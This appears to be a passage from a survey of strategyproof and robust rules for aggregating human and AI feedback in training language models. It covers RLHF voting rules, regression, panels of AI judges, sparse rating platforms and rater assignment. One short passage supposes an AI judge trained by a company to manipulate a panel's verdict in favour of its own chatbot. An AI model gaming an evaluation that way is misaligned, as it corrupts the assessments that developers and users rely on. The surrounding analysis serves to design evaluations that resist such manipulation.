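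The method fails when a majority with a mild preference outvotes a minority with a strong one. In the jokes example, it sets the feature to 1, which gives an average payoff of −0.2, although −1 would give 0.2. Adding raters or comparisons does not help, because a majority vote ignores how strongly raters feel. That is also why it is strategyproof.

Exaggeration can make this worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that raters who play a dominant strategy never reverse the sign of a weight but may exaggerate its size. This exaggeration can reduce welfare if the median and the mean have opposite signs, although Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that it cannot. When the middle of the three raters reported 0.3 instead of 0.1, the total payoff fell from 0 to −0.4.

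### Voting on questions instead of features

The box condition is demanding. A model with 15 features needs a policy for each of the box's 32,768 corners, and some corners can be hard to reach because features are related. For example, more detailed answers tend to be longer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes the set of possible outcomes in a way that shows when it is a box.

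They consider a model that will face a known mix of deployment questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, let α be the features of the first answer minus those of the second, and let p be the probability that the model gives the first. The model's impact is the average of α·(p − 1/2) over the questions, which is how much more of each feature its answers have, on average, than if it chose by tossing a coin. A rater's payoff, relative to coin tossing, is the dot product of the rater's weights and the impact.

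Each question contributes a line segment, because p can be anything from 0 to 1, and the set of possible impacts is the sum of these segments. The edges of this set run parallel to the differences α, so the set is a box along the feature axes only if the two answers to every question differ in just one feature. A developer can sometimes create a box by redefining the features, but only if the differences point in no more than d independent directions, and ordinary answers to many questions will differ in far more directions than that.

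As before, a method is strategyproof exactly when each rater always gets the best impact on their menu. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that nobody has explicitly described all such methods when outcomes can be lotteries, even for a finite list of alternatives, so they study particular families of methods.

In one family of methods, raters vote on each deployment question, and a rule turns the votes into a probability for each answer. A unanimous vote must decide the question, and an extra vote for an answer must never make that answer less likely. Every such method is strategyproof because a rater's payoff is a sum with one term per question, and voting for the preferred answer maximizes each term. Unlike the features, the questions are independent, because a rater's vote on one doesn't restrict their votes on the others.

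The only question for Ivy, Jon and Kim is whether to give A or B. Ivy and Jon prefer B, so B wins a majority vote even if nobody lies. But A has a higher total payoff (1.5, compared with 1.2 for B), because Kim loses more from B than Ivy and Jon together gain.

Another member of the family is random dictatorship. For each question, the developer draws a rater, with probabilities fixed in advance, and gives the answer that rater prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model, rather than one per rater, can match the average impact of this procedure exactly or as closely as the developer likes. Each rater then gets the same average payoff as under the random draw, although the model may answer particular questions differently.

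Random dictatorship can miss good compromises. Suppose two questions decide caution and detail separately, and the impact on each can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Lea's weights are (1.1, 0.9) and Max's are (−0.9, −1.1). Lea's ideal impact is (1, 1) and Max's is (−1, −1), so if each is equally likely to be the dictator, each expects a payoff of 0. With the impact (1, −1), each would win on the question they care about more, Lea on caution and Max on detail, and both would get 0.2. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that for any fixed probabilities, random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. The fraction can fall below 1/k because payoffs relative to coin tossing can be negative.

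### When ordinary RLHF is strategyproof

Ordinary RLHF pools all raters' comparisons and fits a single reward, rather than separate weights for each rater. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, this implicitly applies a voting rule, most notably the Borda count, which scores each answer by counting how many other answers each rater ranks below it and adding up those counts.

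The Borda count is easy to manipulate. Suppose two raters rank four answers P, Q, R, S, and a third ranks them Q, P, R, S. P beats three answers in each of the first two rankings and two in the third, so it scores 8, while Q scores 7. If the third rater moves P to last place, P's score falls to 6 and Q wins.

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favourable result by assuming that the model gives each answer as often as the fitted reward predicts raters would choose it. The Borda count instead describes a policy that always gives the answer with the highest reward. They prove that, under their assumption, the model's impact is the same as if the developer answered each question by drawing a rater at random and copying one of that rater's choices. This holds because, at the best fit, the average of (s − p)·α over all questions is zero, where s is the share of raters' choices that went to the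 first answer and p is the fitted probability. Replacing p with s therefore leaves the impact unchanged. The argument requires the same mix of questions in training and in use.

Suppose raters are decisive, meaning they always choose the answer they value more. Copying a random rater's choice is then a vote on each question, so *pooled RLHF with decisive raters is strategyproof*. If every rater also supplies the same share of the comparisons on every question, pooled RLHF is a random dictatorship.

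The method is not strategyproof when raters are indecisive, because a rater always gains by acting as if their weights were larger. Someone who prefers B to A by a quarter of a point would choose B 56 percent of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, but does better by choosing it every time. Kleine Buening and colleagues count this as misreporting because they treat 56 percent as the honest frequency, a definition they chose to separate strategic lies from the correction of noise. Many people would say that a rater who always picks the answer they prefer is being honest. A developer would worry most about raters choosing the answer they like less, and no rater in this model gains by doing that.

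A developer who trains the policy to always give the highest-reward answer loses this protection, because the fitted reward links the questions through their shared features. Suppose raters decide on one question whether to add detail, and detail will win easily. On another, they choose between caution and detail, and the vote is close. A rater who wants both, but caution more, can vote against detail on the first question. This lowers the fitted weight on detail and can tip the second question towards caution.

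Wojtowicz and colleagues also bound the distance between pooled RLHF and the strategyproof limit. The distance is small if every rater has a clear preference on every question, but near-ties weaken the bound. In data on the allocation of donated kidneys, 23 percent of the comparisons repeated an earlier question, and people changed their choice on only 6.9 percent of the repeats.

### Tests on real preferences

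The kidney data are one of four datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues use to measure how much welfare is lost under random dictatorship compared with the best policy. The others cover which groups should receive donated food, trolley problems from the Moral Machine website, and answers from language models in the Community Alignment dataset, which has 2,387 raters. In each dataset, they fit weights for every person and calculated the welfare under the best policy and under a random dictatorship in which each person is equally likely to be chosen. The table also gives the average split of votes on a question and the share of held-out choices that the fitted weights predicted correctly.

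| Dataset | Average split of votes | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Comparisons per person | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 83 to 17 | 15.7% | 480 | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 80 to 20 | 26.0% | 57 | 74.5% |
| Food donation | 76 to 24 | 31.0% | 45 | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 70 to 30 | 41.8% | 69 | 60.1% |

The loss is smaller where people agree more. If everyone had the same amount at stake and every question split 80 to 20, following the majority would give an average payoff of 0.6 units and random dictatorship would give 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, a loss of 40 percent. Community Alignment's loss is only 26 percent. One likely reason is that its splits vary, and random dictatorship loses little on the lopsided questions, which account for most of the welfare.

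These losses are much larger than the extra distance that the coordinate-wise median usually causes, but far below the worst case. They also depend on the fitted weights, which are poor for the Moral Machine. The fitted probabilities there have a log loss of 1.005, which is worse than the 0.693 from guessing 50 percent every time. Some of the apparent disagreement in that dataset may therefore be noise.

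On Community Alignment, maximizing welfare, pooled RLHF and random dictatorship would each leave some raters worse off than a model that chose at random. Across the four datasets, payoffs varied least under random dictatorship when raters were decisive. Wojtowicz and colleagues also test policies that guarantee every rater a minimum payoff by giving extra weight to raters who would otherwise fall below it. They do not show that these policies are strategyproof, and a rater could gain influence by pretending to be badly off.

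The calculations treat everyone's choices as honest, so they measure the loss from protecting against lies, not how often people lie. They also give a rough idea of how much data the Pessimistic Median of MLEs would need. Its limit on what a rater could gain by lying includes the factor √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per person. This factor is about 0.10 for the kidney data (5 features, 480 comparisons) and about 0.51 for Community Alignment (15 features, 57 comparisons). At 0.51, even before multiplying by the coverage factor and a constant that may be large, the limit hardly restricts what a rater could gain.

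## Which rule suits which kind of feedback

Raters who compare answers often care about the resulting policy, so comparisons needed their own methods. Many developers collect scores instead. The best rule for scores depends on what the raters want, how many of them score each item, and whether anyone will later learn the true answer.

### One score per item

Suppose several raters score the same chatbot answer from 0 to 10, and each wants the final score to be close to their own. The scores lie on a line, so the median is both robust and strategyproof.

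A developer may instead have one score for each of many answers and want to predict the scores of new ones. The usual method, least squares, fits a formula that minimizes the total squared error. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) shows that raters can gain by misreporting their scores under this method. In one example, a search company trains its ranking on grades from paid raters. A rater who loves animals grades a carmaker's website too low for the query "Jaguar", to make room for pages about the cat.

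They also proved that minimizing the total *absolute* error is group strategyproof if each rater supplies one score and cares only about the prediction for that item. The allowed formulas must form a convex set, meaning the average of any two is also allowed, and a fixed rule must break ties. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) follows the same proof and breaks ties in favour of the formula with the smallest norm.

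The reason is much the same as for the median. Suppose a rater's honest score is 8 and the prediction is 6. Reporting 10 instead adds 2 to the total error of every formula with a similar prediction, so the fitted formula is still a local minimum. The total error is convex, so a local minimum is also a global one, and the prediction stays at 6. Reporting less than 6 reverses the rater's pull and cannot raise the prediction. Under least squares, a more distant score pulls harder, so the rater can move the prediction closer to 8 by exaggerating.

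The guarantee can fail when one rater supplies several scores. Suppose the formula must give every answer the same score. Nia scores three answers 1, 1 and 0, and Omar scores two others 0 and 0. The best fit is the median, 0, and its errors on Nia's answers sum to 2. If she changes her 0 to a 1, the fit becomes 1 and its errors against her true scores sum to 1. This limitation is serious because most paid raters score many items. Dekel and colleagues show that payments based on each rater's effect on the others can make any gain from lying very small, given enough data. They found approximately truthful rules without payments only for simple kinds of formula.

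Fitting by absolute error also increases the squared error. If 51 raters report 0 and 50 report 1, the median's total squared error is 50, compared with 25.2 for the mean. The ratio never exceeds 2 for the median, but it can be larger for a formula with d coefficients. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, found the best possible guarantee. They multiply each absolute error by √τ, where τ is the item's leverage, a measure of how strongly the formula can move that item's prediction. Leverage depends only on the items' features, so raters cannot influence it. *The total squared error is then at most d + 1 times the smallest possible, and no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee less.*

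The upper limit has a short proof. Let E be the smallest possible total squared error.

1. Split the list of errors into two perpendicular parts, one that a change of coefficients can alter and one that it cannot. The unalterable part contributes exactly E.
2. The length of the alterable part is at most the weighted sum of absolute errors, because an error of 1 on an item adds at most √τ to that length.
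3. The rule minimizes this weighted sum, so the sum is no larger than it would be under least squares.
4. The leverages add up to d. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weighted sum under least squares is at most √(d·E).
5. The alterable part therefore contributes at most d·E, and the total is at most (d + 1)·E.

A lottery can do better if raters want to minimize their expected absolute error. Huang and colleagues draw about half as many raters as there are coefficients, fit their scores exactly and use least squares for the rest. The expected squared error is then always less than twice the minimum. If raters want to minimize their expected *squared* error, no strategyproof lottery can guarantee less than d + 1 times the minimum. A designer will rarely know which error raters want to minimize, so the deterministic rule is safer.

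Some evidence suggests that these incentives affect behaviour. Huang and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Perote and colleagues that found more misreporting under least squares than under a strategyproof method of fitting a line.

### Panels of AI judges

Developers often have several language models grade an answer on attributes such as correctness and verbosity, then average the grades. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) replace the average with the geometric median. They assume that each model usually returns the true grades plus unbiased noise, but sometimes fails and returns arbitrary grades. On average, the models must fail less than half the time.

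Such failures happen in practice. When software cannot read a judge's reply, it may record zeros for every attribute. Acharya and colleagues found unreadable replies in 0.6 percent of cases on one benchmark and 3.4 percent on another. On the second benchmark, the smallest judge gave unreadable replies 33 percent of the time.

They tested panels of three judges, drawn from 13 models with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, and replaced a random share of the grades with faulty ones. The results depended on the kind of fault:

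- **Grades far off the scale.** With 40 percent of grades faulty, the typical error was about 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median. The scale ran from 0 to 4, so both results were useless, and clipping the grades to the scale would have prevented most of the damage.
- **Grades at a random end of the scale on each attribute.** With 30 percent faulty, a panel with 38 billion parameters in total had an error of 1.45 with the mean and 1.18 with the geometric median. A single judge with 675 billion parameters and the same fault rate had an error of 1.55.
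- **Zeros or inverted grades.** The two rules differed by at most about 0.3.

With no added faults, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4 percent higher than the mean's, and typically about 1 percent higher. This is a small loss of accuracy in return for protection against failures that a developer cannot predict.

The coordinate-wise median did about as well as the geometric median except when each faulty grade was randomly the highest or lowest on the scale. The difference probably comes from cases where most of the panel failed. At a 30 percent fault rate, two or more of three judges fail on about 22 percent of answers, and neither median has a guarantee in those cases. If two faulty judges both give an attribute the lowest grade, so does the coordinate-wise median. The geometric median usually ends up closer to the honest judge. For example, if the honest judge gives middling grades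 on five attributes and the faulty judges choose the same end of the scale on three of them, the coordinate-wise median's error is almost twice the geometric median's.

More judges would help only a little, because language models tend to make similar mistakes. If the correlation between judges' errors is γ, N judges are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)γ) independent ones. Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7. At 0.5, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most two.

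When judges are faulty, the aggregation rule needs to be robust but does not need to be strategyproof, because faulty judges do not adapt their grades to the rule. This is true even of a model that favours its own answers, as long as the bias is fixed. Strategyproofness would matter if a company supplied a judge for a contest that included its own chatbot and trained the judge to move the panel's verdict, because training could then find misreports that manipulate the geometric median.

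The coordinate-wise median would not solve this problem, because a judge that wants top grades for one chatbot would still report top grades. A median would not have made Libor's banks truthful for the same reason. The developer should exclude a judge with such a stake.

### Public platforms with few scores per item

On a public platform, each person scores only a tiny fraction of the items. Some items may attract one malicious rater and no honest ones, and the median is then whatever that rater reports. Allouah and colleagues address this problem in *Robust Sparse Voting*. One of them belongs to the Tournesol Association, whose platform asks volunteers to evaluate online videos.

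To keep each rater's effect within a cap L, Allouah and colleagues replace the median with the quadratically regularized median, the number z that minimizes

z²/(2L) + |z − x₁| + … + |z − xₙ|.

The first term pulls the outcome z towards 0 with force z/L, while each rater pulls it towards their own report with force 1. Removing one rater changes the total pull by at most 1, so the outcome moves by at most L. With L = 0.1, a lone rater who reports 1,000 gets an outcome of 0.1. Five raters who all report 1 get 0.5, and ten or more get 1. If raters have unequal voting rights, each pulls with a force equal to their voting right, so removing a rater moves the outcome by at most L times their voting right.

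This rule is also strategyproof on a single item. It equals the median of the n reports and n + 1 phantoms at −nL, −(n − 2)L, …, nL, so it belongs to Moulin's family. A rater cannot gain by staying away either, because they could get the same outcome by submitting some report.

A platform also has to deal with people who use the scale differently. Allouah and colleagues' full method, Mehestan, has four steps.

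1. Stretch each rater's scores so that they run from 0 to 1.
2. Compare raters who scored the same items. If Pia puts two videos 0.2 apart and Quinn puts them 0.4 apart, Quinn's scores count as a vote for doubling Pia's scale. A capped average combines all such votes.
3. Shift each rater's scores in a similar way, so that everyone has a common zero.
4. Take the quadratically regularized median of the adjusted scores for each item.

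The cap L still holds for the whole method, but strategyproofness may not, because a rater's scores for one video can change how Mehestan rescales other people's scores for another video. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether the whole method is strategyproof.

A tighter cap requires more participation. Suppose all raters agree about the items and differ only in how they use the scale. Mehestan provably recovers their shared opinion, up to a change of scale, if every two raters have scored enough of the same items and each item has more than

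(8/L)·(largest gap between items / smallest gap)²

scores. For four videos with true values −2, −1, 1 and 2, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1. With L = 0.1, the guarantee requires more than 1,280 scores per video.

Mehestan needed far fewer scores in simulations with 150 raters and 300 items. It recovered the true scores well once raters had enough items in common, and setting the cap L to 0.1 reduced its accuracy only slightly. When raters had very few items in common, simply rescaling each person's scores and taking medians worked better. When Allouah and colleagues added malicious raters who scored every item, while honest raters scored only about 8 percent, Mehestan did much better with L = 0.1 than without a cap.

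The cap applies to each account, so F malicious accounts can move a score by up to F·L. A platform therefore also has to stop one person from opening many accounts.

### Tasks whose true answer arrives later

A navigation service might ask drivers how likely it is that a road is congested, and later receive readings from sensors in the road. Hao and Duan study such repeated tasks. In their setting, raters want as much weight as possible in later rounds, rather than an outcome close to their own opinion.

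A rule's regret is its total squared error minus that of the best single rater in hindsight. The median can have a large regret because it doesn't take into account which raters have been reliable. In the example used to prove this, one rater is always right but the median's squared error is at least 1/2 in every round, so its regret after T rounds is at least T/2, even though every rater is honest.

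Hao and Duan instead take a weighted mean. All raters start with equal weight, and after each round the platform multiplies a rater's weight by

1 − α·(report − true answer)²,

where the true answer is 0 or 1 and α is a small step size. If a round has several questions, the platform averages the squared errors first. Suppose a rater thinks the probability of congestion is q and reports r. The expected squared error is

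q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when r = q. Honesty therefore maximizes the rater's expected weight. With N raters and a suitable α, the regret is at most 3·√(T·ln N/2). For five raters and 500 rounds, this is about 60, compared with at least 250 for the median in the example from the proof.

Hedge, a standard method, instead multiplies each rater's weight by e^(−η·error²), where η is a learning rate. It is not strategyproof. With η = 1, a rater who believes the probability is 70 percent does best to report about 81 percent. But the incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears at low learning rates. With η at about 0.05, the value Hao and Duan use for α with five raters and 500 rounds, the best report is only about half a percentage point too high.

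In their simulation of that size, the most accurate rater's share of the weight rose from 20 percent to over 90 percent. They also adapted the method to platforms that can ask only one rater per round. With that version, the most accurate rater's share took 2,500 rounds to reach nearly 80 percent.

Hao and Duan also used the combined reports to fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether a radio channel was busy. Over 20 rounds, their method had the highest win rate and the median came second. The win rate is the share of test questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly and the original model does not, so it ignores questions that only the original model answers correctly. Hedge did badly, which Hao and Duan attribute to misreporting. However, with five raters and the learning rate their theorem recommends for 20 rounds, no rater would gain by exaggerating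 by more than about three percentage points. Hedge's poor result is therefore probably due to raters misreporting by more than they had reason to, or to some other difference between the methods.

Accuracy-based weights require a true answer, so they cannot be used to decide how cautious a chatbot should be. They also concentrate influence. A rater who has earned 90 percent of the weight can move the next estimate by up to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the rule is not robust against someone who builds a good record and then lies. The rule also does not ensure honesty from raters who care about the outcome itself, such as a driver who wants others to avoid a road.

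### Honest raters and the choice of items

Even if every rater is honest, the result depends on who rates what. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies a collector who assigns raters to items to steer the model that learns from their ratings. Suppose Rosa is strict about health advice and Sam is strict about politics. If each rates one answer, the collector can get more "unsafe" ratings by giving Rosa the health answer and Sam the political one than by swapping them.

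No strategyproof rule can, in general, stop whoever collects the ratings from controlling the result by choosing the raters. Suppose three people will rate an answer, and the pool contains at least three who would honestly call it unsafe and at least three who would honestly call it safe. A collector who can tell the two groups apart can pick all three raters from either group, and any rule that returns the raters' shared verdict when they all agree must then return that group's verdict.

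Liu and colleagues prove that a collector can have great power even if everyone must do the same amount of work. In their example, 27 people rank three options, and for each pair of options, 15 people prefer one and 12 prefer the other. If each person compares one pair and nine people compare each pair, the collector can produce any pattern of majorities, including one that reverses all three of the group's majorities by six votes to three. The example relies on close votes. If 23 of the 27 agreed on a pair, the four dissenters could not form a majority of nine.

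In practice, a collector has to predict people's answers from their past ratings. Liu and colleagues simulated this with existing data on the safety of chatbot answers, keeping each person's workload and each panel's demographic make-up fixed. In all four designs, steering towards "unsafe" raised the share of new answers that the trained model flagged, by 63, 5, 9 and 6 percentage points, though the last estimate is statistically compatible with no effect.

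Steering also worked in both directions on hazard ratings of road videos. Forty-eight people each rated 18 of 288 videos, with three ratings per video. On a 100-point scale, the model's average score was 7.0 points higher after upward steering than after downward steering. This gap disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled each person's past ratings among the videos that person had rated, so the collector relied on knowing which content each person was strict about. The collector cannot use general strictness, because a person who is equally strict about everything has the same total effect under every assignment.

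Limiting the collector's choices can reduce the gap. When a public rule fixed half of the assignments without using people's ratings, the gap fell from 7.0 to 2.8 points with no loss of ratings. Requiring each person to rate a set number of videos of each type helped less, and similar quotas did not reduce the gap for chatbot answers.

Raters who choose their own items can create a similar bias without a collector, for example if only a video's fans rate it. A cap on individual influence limits how far each fan can move the score, but many fans together can still move it a long way. Assigning items at random avoids this bias, as long as people rate what they receive.

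| Feedback | What raters want | Protection that matters most | Suitable rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per item | A final score or prediction close to their own | Robustness and strategyproofness | Median, or a formula fitted by absolute error | Squared error up to 2 times the minimum for the median, or d + 1 times for a formula |
| AI judges grading several attributes | Nothing, but they sometimes fail | Robustness | Geometric median | Slightly larger errors when no judge fails |
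| Public platform with few scores per item | Scores close to their own, or to do harm | A cap on each person's influence | Quadratically regularized median, after rescaling | Scores stay near 0 until enough people take part |
| Repeated tasks with a true answer later | More weight in future rounds | Incentives for honesty | Weighted mean, with weights based on squared error | Influence concentrates on a few raters |
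| Honest raters whose items someone selects | To give their honest opinion | Control over who rates what | Any suitable rule above, with random or public assignment | Less freedom to match raters to items |
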